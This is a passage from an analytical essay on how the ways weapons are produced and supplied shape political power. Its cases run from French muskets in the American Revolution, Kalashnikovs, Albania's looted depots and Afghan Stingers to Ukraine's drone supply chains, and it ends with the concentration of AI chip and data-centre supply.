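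Later shipments were better. France kept improving its muskets, so it had plenty of slightly outdated ones to spare, and these became the Continental Army's main firearm, according to Colonial Williamsburg's *Model 1763 Infantry Musket and Bayonet*. *The Gunpowder Shortage* (Dick, 2013) cites estimates that France supplied up to 90 per cent of the American weapons in the Saratoga campaign of 1777.

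France's main advantage was the size of its workforce. According to the American Revolution Institute's *Fabrique Royale Des Armes Establie Anozon Pres Charleville en 1688*, a royal inspector who described Saint-Étienne in 1778 thought that thirty thousand people lived in and around the town and all worked at the forges. Orwell considered only how hard it is to make one musket, which a single smith can do, but arming an army within a year or two takes thousands of smiths and someone to organise and pay them.

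American gunsmiths increasingly repaired old guns and assembled new ones from used parts. American Rifleman's *American-Made Muskets In The Revolutionary War* describes individual muskets with parts from as many as five countries. A foreign supplier would have gained little by withholding spare parts from gunsmiths who could work this way.

Gunpowder was a much greater weakness. According to Dick, the colonies had only one powder mill in 1775 because they had found it cheaper to import powder from Britain and had let their own mills decay. New mills soon opened, but they ran short of saltpetre, the main ingredient. One way to make it was to soak soil in urine, but the soil took half a year or more to be ready.

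Historians disagree about how much powder the Americans made. Gilbert's *Gunpowder Production in Post-Revolutionary Maryland* (1957) says that more than 90 per cent came from abroad in the first two and a half years of the war, whereas Barna says that the colonies had produced about a third of what they needed by 1777. Much of the difference is probably powder that American mills made with imported saltpetre, which could count as American or foreign. Estimates of what France sent range from over one million pounds (Revolutionary War Journal, *Gunpowder and its Supply in the American Revolution*) to about two million by the end of 1777 (Smithsonian magazine, *How an American Merchant, a French Official and a Pioneering Chemist Smuggled*). On any of these figures, the rebels could not have kept fighting with local materials alone.

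The American army's continuing need for large amounts of gunpowder therefore gave France leverage. In August 1775 George Washington, the American commander, found that he had only half a pound of powder for each man. As late as 1780 his chief of artillery calculated that a siege of New York would need more powder than the army could expect to have. Barna thinks that the army was well supplied after reforms in 1778, apart from some local shortages, but most of its supplies still depended on trade with Europe.

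But France could not easily use this leverage to control the Americans, because it wanted to weaken Britain and cutting off the powder would have helped Britain. The Americans needed France less once the fighting was nearly over, and in 1782 their negotiators agreed preliminary peace terms with Britain without consulting the French, although the treaty of alliance ruled out a separate peace.

The war also changed who owned the muskets. In 1775 men came to camp with their own guns, much like Weber's self-equipped warriors. By February 1777 Congress owned so many that it ordered them stamped "United States" to discourage theft. But privately owned guns remained important in the local militia. Barna cites the historian John Shy, who found that the militia did best at suppressing loyalists and keeping political control of a district after the main army had left. Widely held muskets thus gave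 power to one side of a divided population.

Muskets gave ordinary people less power against the new governments. In January 1787 about 1,500 armed Massachusetts farmers, angry about debts and taxes, marched on the arsenal at Springfield. The state's militia drove them off with cannon. Seven years later the federal government began making muskets at Springfield on the French pattern.

The Revolution fits Orwell's explanation of the rifle quite well, although it does not support his explanation of the musket. Several countries could make muskets in large numbers, smugglers could carry them by ship, and at least one of those countries wanted the rebels to have them.

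### The Kalashnikov and its many factories

The Soviet Union adopted the AK-47, an automatic rifle designed by Mikhail Kalashnikov, in 1949. Making it in quantity requires expensive machinery. The version introduced in 1959 had a body of pressed sheet steel, which made each rifle cheaper to produce once a factory had the presses. The rifle therefore resembles weapon B in the earlier example, which few could make but every household could afford, except that buyers did not have to repay the cost of the factory, because the Soviet state had already paid for it to arm its own soldiers.

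The Soviet Union also shared the design. China, Poland, East Germany, Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania and North Korea made versions with Soviet help or permission, and Yugoslavia made one without a licence. Many of these countries also made cartridges for it. A government that quarrelled with one supplier could therefore go to another. Albania turned to China when it broke with the Soviet Union in 1961, and made its own copies after its alliance with China ended in 1978.

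Some makers gave rifles to movements they favoured. Frelimo, which fought Portuguese rule in Mozambique, received Soviet and Chinese weapons, and a Kalashnikov still appears on the country's flag. Frelimo took power at independence in 1975 and allowed no other legal party until 1990. For most of that time it was at war with Renamo, a rebel movement backed first by Rhodesia and then by South Africa. Renamo's fighters also carried Kalashnikovs. The rifle helped Mozambicans end foreign rule, as Orwell would have expected, but it did not give them a say in who governed them afterwards.

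By the 1980s the Soviet Union had lost control of the Kalashnikov design. The CIA was buying Kalashnikov-type rifles from China and Egypt for Afghans fighting the Soviet army.

### What sets the price of a Kalashnikov

Kalashnikovs are much the same everywhere, so differences in their price can show a good deal about how they are distributed. In *Weaponomics*, Killicoat used field reports and journalists' accounts to build the first index of the rifles' prices across countries and years. He then estimated a model that covers supply and demand together, because a war, for example, makes more people want rifles but also brings more rifles into the country.

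Killicoat found that his measures of barriers to illegal trade consistently helped to explain the price of a Kalashnikov. After he controlled for other influences, the collapse of the Soviet Union mattered less than people generally believe. Kalashnikovs were on average over 200 dollars cheaper in African countries than elsewhere, and Salon's *How is an AK-47 like a QWERTY keyboard?* (2007) reports that Killicoat thought porous borders were the main reason.

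The Small Arms Survey (2007), a research project in Geneva, likewise concluded that better enforcement of gun laws raises prices. It also reported an extreme case in Iraq, where the price of a basic AK-47 with a wooden stock rose about fivefold, from 80–150 dollars in 2003 to 400–800 dollars in 2006. Making a Kalashnikov had become no harder, but Iraqis wanted rifles for protection, crime and war all at once, and foreign troops kept neighbouring countries from fully meeting the demand.

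The price data have weaknesses. Reporters may be more likely to record surprising prices, and a single buyer in a market may pay much more per gun than a militia that buys a truckload. The exact model and condition of a gun are also hard to establish, as the Small Arms Survey acknowledges. These problems make the size of any one effect uncertain, but they could hardly explain a fivefold rise.

### Albania in 1997

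Enver Hoxha, Albania's communist dictator until 1985, filled tunnels and depots across the country with weapons. In early 1997 several pyramid schemes collapsed and Albanians lost about 1.5 billion dollars in savings, according to the Humanitarian Practice Network's *Albania (May 1997)*. Mass protests followed, and crowds began to loot the depots.

The Global Initiative gives the losses as 549,775 weapons, more than 839 million rounds of ammunition and 16 million explosives. The United Nations' *Press Briefing by Under-Secretary-General for Disarmament Affairs* (1999) gives a higher figure of 650,000 weapons, and RFE/RL (2001) reports a UN estimate of 1.5 billion rounds. Even the lower figures amount to one weapon for every five or six of Albania's three million people, and about 1,500 rounds for each weapon. If all the ammunition had been the right kind, the owner of one weapon could have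 fired 100 rounds a year for fifteen years. The factories that made the rifles could not have disarmed Albanians by refusing to sell them cartridges.

It is hard to know how much the looted guns contributed to President Sali Berisha's fall. They seemed at first to give ordinary people real power, as armed committees took over towns in the south and demanded that he resign. His party lost early elections in June, and he left office in July. But the protests had begun before the looting, much of the army had deserted, and thousands of foreign troops under Italian command were in the country when people voted.

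The rifles that let citizens defy Berisha did not bring order, and criminal gangs used them to defy his successors. AIM's *Albania* (1997), a report from Tirana that September, describes killings and terror in the north and south under the new coalition government. In 1998 Albania's president asked the UN for help in collecting the weapons, which the UN described as a threat to the country's new democracy.

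The weapons may have had a larger political effect abroad. IWPR's *Albania* reports that around 150,000 of them were believed to have reached ethnic Albanian guerrillas in Kosovo and Macedonia. The Yugoslav army withdrew from Kosovo in 1999 only after eleven weeks of NATO bombing, and the guerrillas there could hardly have driven it out with rifles alone. But their fighting had helped turn Kosovo into an international crisis, and some of their leaders later governed it.

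Albania got many of the weapons back, partly by offering local investment in exchange for them. By 2005 collectors had recovered nearly 223,000 weapons, or about 41 per cent, but only 118 million rounds, or 14 per cent of the ammunition. GSDRC puts the number of weapons collected at 200,000 and the number still in civilian hands at another 200,000. These figures and the 150,000 that went abroad add up to exactly 550,000, so the civilian figure may have been calculated by subtraction rather than counted. Albania continued to hold competitive elections while these guns were still hidden in people's homes.

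### Stingers for Afghanistan

The Stinger is a shoulder-fired missile that homes in on aircraft. Unlike the Kalashnikov, it had no rival makers that Afghan fighters could turn to. From 1986 the United States supplied them with Stingers through Pakistan, so it controlled both production and the first stage of distribution.

That control ended on delivery. In March 1988 Richard Armitage, an assistant secretary of defence, said the United States could recover the missiles still on their way or in storage in Pakistan, but "the rest we have no control over". The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that the CIA had at first objected to supplying Stingers for much the same reason.

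The CIA then tried to buy the missiles back. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Bidding to Regain Missiles Sent to Afghans* (1993) reports that the agency asked for 55 million dollars in July 1993, more than five times the previous allocation, because other buyers were outbidding it on the black market, where a missile cost upwards of 100,000 dollars. Slate puts the programme's budget at 65 million dollars, about twice the cost of the 1,000 missiles originally supplied, which means each had cost about 32,500 dollars. The CIA was now offering between 100,000 and perhaps 200,000 dollars per missile, so 65 million dollars would have bought back between 325 and 650.

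The offers pushed up the black-market price. Slate quotes an expert who pointed out that sellers could use the money to buy cheaper anti-aircraft missiles, and a former intelligence officer who called the effort an abysmal failure. Rare Historical Photos, a popular history site, claims that about 600 of the missiles sought were still missing in 1996 and that some had reached Iran, Croatia and Sri Lanka, among other countries. That figure is uncertain because the site also says the United States had collected most of them.

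But a Stinger does not stay usable for as long as a rifle, because it needs a working battery. An analyst told RFE/RL years later that many of the missiles would have deteriorated by then, and he doubted that even the CIA knew how many still worked. The United States could refuse to supply new batteries, but this would disarm people only slowly, and it did not help in 1993, when officials feared an attack on an American airliner. The Afghan government later offered to buy leftover Stingers whether they worked or not, according to the Associated Press' *Kabul to buy US-made Stinger missiles*.

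The Stinger did not spread political power among Afghans. The missiles went to armed parties, and Pakistan's intelligence service had a large say in which ones. After the Soviet withdrawal, those parties fought one another for control of the country. The missile may not have contributed much to the withdrawal either. It was effective against aircraft, but an article in Small Wars Journal argues that it had little or no influence on the Soviet decision to leave.

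### A billion guns under many governments

Small Arms Survey's *Global Firearms Holdings* gives the latest worldwide estimate of gun ownership, which is for 2017. Of just over one billion guns, civilians held 857 million, armed forces 133 million and police forces 23 million. Civilians had more than five times as many guns as the armed forces and police combined. The estimate for civilians had been 650 million in 2006, but some of the increase is due to better reporting. The military figure is probably the least reliable, because few governments publish how many guns their forces have.

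These guns are very unevenly spread. American civilians own about four in ten of the world's firearms, according to the Small Arms Survey. But the United States ranks only fifth for military firearms, behind Russia, China, North Korea and Ukraine (Inquirer, *Report says over 1 billion small arms in world, up from 2007*).

Heavily armed countries are not mostly democracies, as they should be if widespread ownership made people free. Civilians own many guns in the United States and Finland, which have long been democracies, but also in Yemen, where armed groups have divided the country between them. Many Iraqi households owned guns under Saddam Hussein's harsh dictatorship. Japan and China both have few privately owned guns, but only Japan is a democracy.

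A supporter could reply that Quigley's argument was about the best weapons available, not just any gun. Today's civilians mostly own pistols, shotguns and rifles, while governments have tanks and aircraft. This reply defends the theory, but it also means that the theory no longer gives civilian guns much political importance. A better question is when people with rifles can resist a government that has stronger weapons.

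Iraq in 1991 suggests part of an answer. After the army's defeat in Kuwait, rebels with rifles, many of them soldiers, seized most of the cities in the Shia south and the Kurdish north. The government retook them within weeks with tanks, artillery and helicopters. But in the north, American, British and French aircraft then kept Iraqi planes and helicopters away, and the Kurdish parties were already experienced and had their own fighters. Government troops withdrew from much of the region that October, and the Kurds elected a parliament in 1992. By 1994 the two main Kurdish parties were fighting each other.

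## Weapons made in small workshops: from resistance guns to Ukraine's drones

The Kurdish fighters, like the Albanians and the Afghans, carried weapons made in distant factories. The production argument should be stronger for weapons that people can make in small workshops, because a government that wants to control those weapons has to find and watch all of their many makers.

In occupied Poland, the Home Army, the main underground force, produced a submachine gun called the Błyskawica ("lightning"). Secret workshops in Warsaw had made about 700 by 1944, when the Home Army had more than 300,000 members. The gun fired the same cartridges as German submachine guns, so fighters could use ammunition that was captured, bought on the black market or dropped by parachute. The engineers who designed the gun took their plans to the Home Army's command, which ordered the guns and decided who would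 carry them. The workshops armed a few hundred soldiers in an existing army, and their workers had no say in how it fought.

Gunsmiths in Darra Adam Khel, a town in north-western Pakistan, have copied foreign guns largely by hand since the late nineteenth century. Journalists have reported that they made several hundred guns a day at the trade's height, but nobody has published a reliable count. The gunsmiths buy their steel, much of it scrap, and their customers mostly need factory-made cartridges. Nobody commanded the gunsmiths, who sold to any tribesman, smuggler or militant who could pay, and until 2018 the town was in a tribal belt where most of Pakistan's laws did not apply. Widely held guns helped the Pashtun tribes keep first British and then Pakistani officials at a distance, which is the power to refuse that Quigley described. But the town could not keep out the Pakistani Taliban,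 who controlled it in the late 2000s until the army drove them out.

After Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, its opponents formed hundreds of local armed groups. Some groups 3D-printed guns from plans that a designer in Europe had published online. Reports describe small batches but give no reliable total. The groups still had to obtain printers, plastic, metal parts and cartridges, and fighters who could capture or buy military rifles generally preferred those. Some groups took orders from the National Unity Government, formed by ousted members of parliament, while others followed older ethnic armies or only their own leaders.

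The ease of making these weapons therefore did not determine who gave the orders. It helped people who had no other source of guns, but gun production reached a large scale only at Darra, where gunsmiths had a century to build up their trade. Ukraine went from making a few thousand home-made drones a year to making millions in about three years.

### From home workshops to underground factories

First-person-view drones, or FPVs, are small aircraft flown by a pilot wearing goggles that show the view from an onboard camera. Most carry an explosive and fly straight into the target. Some cost less than 500 dollars, according to *Drones* (Tollast, 2025), a study for the London research institute RUSI. Such figures often leave out labour, the explosive and the pilot's equipment.

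Ukraine hardly made any drones when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022. *Building the Arsenal*, a survey by a Ukrainian military research group (the Snake Island Institute) and an industry association, estimates that Ukraine made 3,000 to 5,000 drones that year and imported 530,000, almost all from China. Many of the imports were Mavics, camera drones that the Chinese company DJI makes for civilians.

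According to *Game of drones*, a study by the Polish research centre OSW, the Ukrainian state underfunded its drone units early in the war. Volunteers raised money to equip them, and people began assembling drones in makeshift home workshops. A single Russian missile could not destroy an industry spread across small workshops, and a workshop could build exactly what a particular unit wanted. But quality varied a good deal, and the Unmanned Systems Forces, the military branch Ukraine created for drones in 2024, ended up with more than 250 models.

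Snake Island Institute counts 7 drone manufacturers in 2022, 87 in 2023 and more than 500 in 2024. *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, 2026) counts more than 160 manufacturers of first-person-view (FPV) drones.

Many of these companies are no longer small workshops. In ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones*, an interview from early 2026, Catarina Buchatskiy of the Snake Island Institute calls the garage industry a myth, at least since 2023. She describes production lines with hundreds of employees, often underground to protect them from Russian strikes, and one factory that makes 10,000 drones a month. The largest FPV makers grew to this size in two or three years, funded mostly by state contracts and their own earnings.

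Small workshops still do work that suits them. The Kyiv Independent's *'Little by little away from China'* describes a company in a converted basement that winds its own spools of optical fibre for drones steered through a cable. The same outlet's *Ukraine builds drone parts at home as China weaponizes supply chain* describes two developers near the Russian border who are replacing a faulty video transmitter in an imported drone for a brigade that has thousands of them.

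### Capacity, output and plans

Published figures for Ukraine's drones often seem to contradict each other because they measure different things. Output is the number of drones makers finished, capacity is the number they could finish with enough orders and parts, and a plan is what a government hopes to make or buy. Some figures cover only FPVs, while others include bombers, reconnaissance aircraft and other types.

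The sources also differ in authority. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* takes its title from a target a deputy defence minister announced. UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) reports an interview with Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament who does not speak for the ministry. OKDiario's *Hito histórico en la industria militar*, a Spanish news article that attributes its delivery figure to the Defence Ministry, is the weakest source.

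| Year | What the figure measures | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Output, all drones | 800,000 | Euromaidan Press |
| 2024 | Output, all drones | 2.2 million | OSW |
| 2024 | Government contracts, all drones | 1.6 million | OSW |
| 2025 | Output, all drones | At least 4 million | Euromaidan Press |
| 2025 | Planned purchases, FPVs | 4.5 million | Tollast |
| 2025 | Deliveries to the forces, FPVs | 3 million | OKDiario |
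| 2026 | Capacity, FPVs | More than 8 million a year | National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine |
| 2026 | Capacity, FPVs | Up to 5 million a year | ChinaTalk |
| 2026 | Planned output, all drones | 7 million | Euromaidan Press |
| 2026 | Planned output, FPVs | 8–9 million | UA.News |

The two plans for 2026 cannot both be right, since FPVs cannot outnumber all drones. The two capacity figures also differ widely, although both date from early 2026, and the council does not explain how it arrived at the higher one. Output is probably the most reliable guide to what the army receives. It has roughly doubled each year since 2023, but in 2025 it was still well below the capacity the council announced in January 2026.

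If the council is right, many production lines stand idle for lack of orders or parts. Makers with idle lines have to compete for contracts, which strengthens the buyer. Production may also be less dispersed than the number of firms suggests. Thirty-four factories making 10,000 drones a month each could have produced all 4 million drones of 2025.

### Many assemblers, few makers of parts

A workshop needs little equipment to assemble bought parts, so the capacity cost of this last stage is low. In *dispersed assembly*, many firms build the finished item from parts they buy, while in *dispersed production* many firms also make the parts and materials. Ukraine has dispersed assembly but only a little dispersed production.

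Euromaidan Press, using Snake Island Institute figures, reported in late 2025 that Ukrainian makers covered 70 per cent of the need for communication systems and 55 per cent for analogue video transmitters. They made only 25 per cent of the flight controllers for Ukrainian FPVs, and 14 per cent of the thermal cameras and electric motors. (A flight controller is the circuit board that keeps the drone steady and turns the pilot's commands into motor speeds.)

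Even parts made in Ukraine usually contain foreign components. One Ukrainian company's flight controllers contain chips and sensors from European and Japanese firms. Snake Island Institute found that a cheap chip which shows speed and battery level on the pilot's screen comes only from China. Western firms make chips that could replace it, but these cost much more and are harder to fit. Ukrainian workshops assemble battery packs from cells made in China, South Korea and Taiwan. Four Ukrainian companies make thermal cameras, which let pilots see at night, but they buy the sensors and lenses abroad.

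Drone motors show how hard it is to replace an imported part at wartime volumes. Ukraine had no maker of them in 2023. Motor-G, a Ukrainian firm, spent a year and a half developing a motor, began mass production in December 2024, and was approaching 100,000 motors a month by August 2025, according to Kyiv Independent. Its factory is probably the largest of its kind in Europe. But the defence minister said in 2025 that Ukraine needed 400,000 unmanned systems a month. If all of them were FPVs, which typically have four motors each, they would need 1.6 million motors a month. Motor-G's output would be enough for about 25,000 drones, or about 6 per cent of the target.

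Motor-G also imports its magnets. Drone motors need strong, light magnets, and only those made with neodymium, a rare-earth metal, perform well enough. China makes more than 80 per cent of these magnets and refines 98 per cent of rare earths, according to Snake Island Institute. Some of Ukraine's rare-earth deposits lie in Russian-occupied territory, and mining them would be very expensive in any case. A Ukrainian company that set out in 2024 to build an FPV drone entirely from local parts succeeded with most of them but still had to use Chinese magnets.

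Price discourages Ukrainian firms from going further. A small power transistor costs 20 to 30 cents from a Chinese distributor, while a comparable American or German one may cost $1 to $1.50. Ukraine's tax rules also discouraged them. In 2023 parliament exempted imported drones and finished components from value added tax and customs duty but kept the tax on materials such as motor magnets. A firm that imported magnets to make motors in Ukraine therefore paid tax that an importer of finished Chinese motors did not.

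Orwell's rule leads to different answers for FPV drones at different stages of production. Almost anyone can assemble one, as with Orwell's musket, but very few countries can make the magnets. The stage that is hardest to replace limits output, so counting only workshops overlooks that limit.

### What China's export limits have done

The first Chinese restrictions came from a company, DJI, which suspended direct sales to both Ukraine and Russia in April 2022. In September 2023 the Chinese government began requiring licences to export drone engines, thermal imaging equipment and radio gear. In September 2024 it restricted many more parts, including flight controllers, frames, motors and cameras, and in April 2025 it began requiring licences for several rare earths and some magnets.

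Of the 30 manufacturers in the Snake Island Institute survey, 12 reported delays in deliveries from China. Some parts had already tripled in price by February 2024. Makers got round the limits by buying through intermediaries in Poland, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. The head of the drone maker Vyriy said these routes added only 1 or 2 per cent to the price, and that the delays were a bigger problem.

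Dispersed buying made the limits easier to evade. Buchatskiy told ChinaTalk that suppliers sometimes sell to Ukraine through shell companies, which close when exposed and reopen under another name. A seller who loses one route to hundreds of small buyers can usually find another. But when the state could not buy Mavic drones in bulk, volunteers could not buy enough to make up for it, and by early 2026 the front was short of them.

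Russia has an advantage here, although the official limits apply to both sides. Tollast reports that direct drone shipments from China to Russia in the first half of 2024 were worth $14.5 million, 72 times the value of Ukraine's direct purchases. The real gap was smaller, because Ukraine bought so much through third countries. Russian firms have also bought manufacturers. The founder of TAF Drones, a large Ukrainian company, was negotiating to buy the whole output of a Chinese factory that made about 100,000 motors a month when Russian buyers bought the factory.

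Customs figures probably overstate how far Ukraine has reduced its dependence on Chinese drone parts. China's share of imported drone parts, by value, fell from nearly 90 per cent at the beginning of 2024 to about 38 per cent in the first half of 2025, according to the Snake Island Institute. UA.News' *China’s share of direct drone parts supplies falls to 28%*, relaying a Taipei Times report, gives 28 per cent for the first eight months of 2026, but notes that parts declared as Polish or Czech may well be Chinese. In the Snake Island Institute's survey, 29 of the 30 manufacturers still imported parts from China.

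Manufacturers' claims need similar care. In Defense Daily's *Ukrainian Defense Companies Moving To All Domestic Production Of Components*, from March 2026, the head of a Ukrainian drone software company estimated that Ukraine makes 80 to 90 per cent of "first-level components", such as motors, frames, radios and cameras. The figure for motors and thermal cameras had been 14 per cent a few months earlier. Domestic production was growing quickly, but such a large jump is hard to believe, and he may have meant only the better drones. He also said that the camera sensors and battery cells inside those components still came from China.

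Ukraine's drone industry has become less dependent on Chinese parts, though. Vyriy's founder says the company relied on China for nearly 90 per cent of the components in its attack drones three years ago and now gets 70 to 80 per cent of them from Ukrainian makers. Battery makers have switched to Korean, Taiwanese and American cells at similar prices. Thermal sensors are much harder to replace, because Europe makes about 600,000 a year and Ukraine needs an estimated 4 million.

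Replacing every Chinese part with a Western one could raise costs by up to 60 per cent, according to the founder of TAF, and UA.News adds that output would fall by a comparable amount. But on a fixed budget, a 60 per cent rise in costs would cut the number of drones by only about 37 per cent, from 100 to 62 or 63. For output to fall by 60 per cent, costs would have to rise by 150 per cent, or Western parts would have to be in short supply.

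Industry experts disagree about whether China would ever stop supplies altogether. Snake Island Institute warns that a single decision in Beijing could destroy the basis of Ukraine's drone industry, though it and its industry partner also want allies to invest in Ukrainian factories. OSW thinks that limits on Ukraine alone would achieve little and that China is unlikely to impose an embargo on everyone. Buchatskiy estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of Ukrainian manufacturers do not see China as a threat, because its suppliers earn too much from the war. So far they have been right, but if the Chinese government accepted the loss of that income, Ukraine could not replace Chinese magnets and sensors for years.

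### How units get their drones

An FPV comes close to being an amateur weapon in Quigley's sense, because it costs 500 dollars, which many people could save in a year. But most FPVs fly only once, whereas the owner of a Colt revolver could use it for decades. OSW estimates that 60 to 80 per cent of FPV strikes fail to destroy their target, and that a brigade needs about 2,500 FPVs a month but uses only several hundred. Meeting that need would cost 15 million dollars a year. A brigade's stocks would soon run out without new deliveries, so it depends on whoever keeps paying for them.

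The state pays for most drones. In 2024 it signed contracts worth 114 billion hryvnias, according to OSW, but only 15.4 billion, about 14 per cent, went through open tenders. Wartime rules kept the rest secret. OSW links this secrecy to corruption scandals that reportedly reached senior officials and people close to President Zelensky.

Brigades had more freedom to buy for themselves in 2023. Cities could pass on 10 to 100 per cent of the income tax they collected to the units registered there, which spent it on drones, often bought directly from small workshops. Around the end of that year the government redirected this tax to the central budget. It later restored some of this freedom, and from early 2025 the Defence Ministry paid combat brigades a total of about 2.5 billion hryvnias a month to buy drones. Charities and city councils also still give drones to units.

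Official approval limits which drones units may buy. Since December 2024, suppliers have needed certificates that their drones meet set standards, along with expert assessments that authorise each model for military use. The rules were meant to reduce the confusing variety of models, but OSW says they slowed urgent purchases and gave officials new opportunities for corruption. In June 2025 the ministry launched DOT-Chain Defence, an online system through which brigades in key sectors order FPVs directly from approved makers. Brigades choose their own drones, but only a dozen or so manufacturers had permission to sell through the system when OSW described it.

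The government also rewards units for results through a scheme called Army of Drones Bonus. A unit submits video of a hit, and officials check it and award points. The unit spends its points on drones and other equipment in an online market, and the state pays the maker. Officials set the points for each kind of target. In 2025, they doubled the reward for killing a Russian soldier from 6 points to 12, while a destroyed tank was worth up to 40. Officials can therefore influence what hundreds of drone units attack without giving direct orders.

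The government cannot rely on points alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that two units start with 100 drones each, use every drone once per round, and earn enough points from each hit to buy four more. A unit that hits with 30 per cent of its drones will have 120 after one round and about 173 after three. A unit that hits with 15 per cent will have 60 after one round and about 22 after three. The second unit may have worse pilots, but it may face heavier jamming or have fewer targets, and it still has to defend its part of the front. Some soldiers have also complained that units claim one another's hits or attack vehicles already out of action.

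Buchatskiy told ChinaTalk that many units take drones apart when they arrive and rebuild them in their own workshops near the front. They almost always replace the video transmitter, because no factory can predict which radio frequencies Russian jamming will leave open. The soldiers can then tell the maker what went wrong. An analyst in UA.News says that Ukrainian firms can redesign a drone within days, while changes to foreign supplies can take months.

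### Who gained from dispersed assembly

Ukraine's drone industry went from a net loss of more than 2 billion hryvnias in 2022 to a net profit of more than 13.8 billion in 2024, according to OSW. But drone makers did not gain much independence, because hundreds of them compete for one main customer, the state, which also certifies their products and decides whether they may export. The government did not license the first export of finished combat drones to the United States Army until 1 July 2026, according to UA.News. If a maker refuses the ministry's terms, the ministry can usually find another firm to assemble the same kind of drone. People who build drones at home have even less bargaining power, since few of them can afford certification.

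Front-line units gained the most practical control. They choose many of their drones, rebuild them, and use them to find and strike targets with fewer steps in between. Ukrainian military sources told OSW that around a dozen operators with enough drones can hold several kilometres of front that used to need dozens of soldiers in trenches.

This freedom has not made the units independent of their superiors, and the state can still remove the commander of its drone forces. In 2025 the leadership replaced Vadym Sukharevskyi, the founding commander of the Unmanned Systems Forces, with Robert Brovdi, who led one of the best-known drone units. OSW thinks the commander-in-chief wanted someone who depended on him and did not want to work with Sukharevskyi, who had considerable authority in the army.

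The state lost some control in 2022 and 2023, when volunteers and city councils paid for many drones and chose which units got them. It regained most of that control by taking over the funding, without owning the factories. The people who built drones at home wanted the army to have them, so home assembly did not arm citizens against their government. It is too early to know how so many cheap drones and trained pilots will affect Ukrainian politics in peacetime, since the country cannot hold national elections under martial law.

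Orwell's rule fits the war between Ukraine and Russia better. Drones that were simple to assemble helped Ukraine, the weaker country, make up for shortages of shells and soldiers. But Orwell also said that a simple weapon helps the weak only until someone finds an answer to it. According to OSW, jamming may have stopped up to 75 per cent of both sides' drones in 2024, and Russia now builds the same kinds of drone in huge numbers.

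Chinese suppliers have the power Ukraine finds hardest to escape. At first they also had some control over drones they had already sold. DJI drones transmitted signals that revealed their pilots' locations to anyone with the right receiver, and Ukrainians had to modify the software to prevent this, according to Tollast. A Chinese company that supplies magnets for a Ukrainian drone has no such control, because it can't stop the magnets from working. But most FPVs fly only once, so a supplier that stops selling parts can still reduce the number in use within weeks or months, depending on stocks.

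European money has not removed this limit. In April 2026 the European Commission let Ukraine spend a package of about 6 billion euros on drones with more than 35 per cent of their components, by value, from outside the approved countries. CNA's *China's grip on drone components complicates Europe's defence self-reliance* reports that Ukrainian and European firms could not supply enough in time and that, according to people familiar with the decision, it allowed purchases of Chinese parts. The Chinese government can therefore reduce the number of drones Ukraine builds, but it cannot decide which units receive them or what they attack.

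## Chips and data centres: how concentrated the making of compute is

Ukraine's drone makers rely on China for magnets and thermal sensors, but they can buy many of their other parts from firms in several countries. The supply chain for AI chips is much more concentrated. At several steps between a blank silicon wafer and a working data centre, three or fewer companies supply nearly the whole world, and one step has a single supplier.

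### From the lithography machine to the data centre

Chipmakers use lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon with light, and the finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. Sastry and colleagues point out that the machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a newcomer could not catch up quickly. Older machines can replace them up to a point. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has made fairly advanced processors by exposing the same layer several times, which is slower and ruins more chips.

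Most companies that design AI chips hire a contract chipmaker to produce them, usually TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC had 72.5 per cent of all contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026), compared with 5.9 per cent for Samsung and 5.4 per cent for SMIC (The Tribune, *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). These shares include cheap chips for televisions and power supplies, so they understate TSMC's lead in AI chips. For chips with finer circuits, Sastry and colleagues put TSMC's share of contract production at about 90 per cent in 2020, with Samsung making the rest.

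AI chips also need very fast memory, which manufacturers mount beside the processor in the same package. Three companies make nearly all of this high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

Chip design looks slightly less concentrated than manufacturing. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the data-centre GPU market at more than 90 per cent in 2024, but that figure leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, counts five main designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Their chips provide the large majority of the world's AI compute. All of them except Huawei depend on TSMC to make their chips, so competition between designers does little to reduce the concentration in manufacturing.

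Most of the finished chips go to a few very large buyers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. The count does not include every owner, so the true share may be somewhat different.

These companies keep many of their chips in large data centres. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November, with 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment. Amazon owns the site and Anthropic, an AI developer, uses it. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis came next, with 946 megawatts, then OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824. An undated Epoch AI page lists 1,246 megawatts for Colossus 2, which would put it first. By either count, the three largest sites are in the United States, and each can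 draw more power than the city of San Diego uses on average.

The cost of such sites keeps most buyers out. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compiled the October spending plans of the four largest investors:

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion |

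Some of this money pays for other things, such as Amazon's warehouses, but AI accounts for most of the recent growth. Even these companies are struggling to pay for it. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google, Amazon and Meta all spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter, and that the four companies lost a combined $900 billion in market value the day after publishing their results. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, plans to invest another $88.1 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times.

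### Why compute looks governable

Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that governments could use this concentration to regulate AI. Training a model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute, and they thought compute was the easiest of these to regulate because it has four useful properties.

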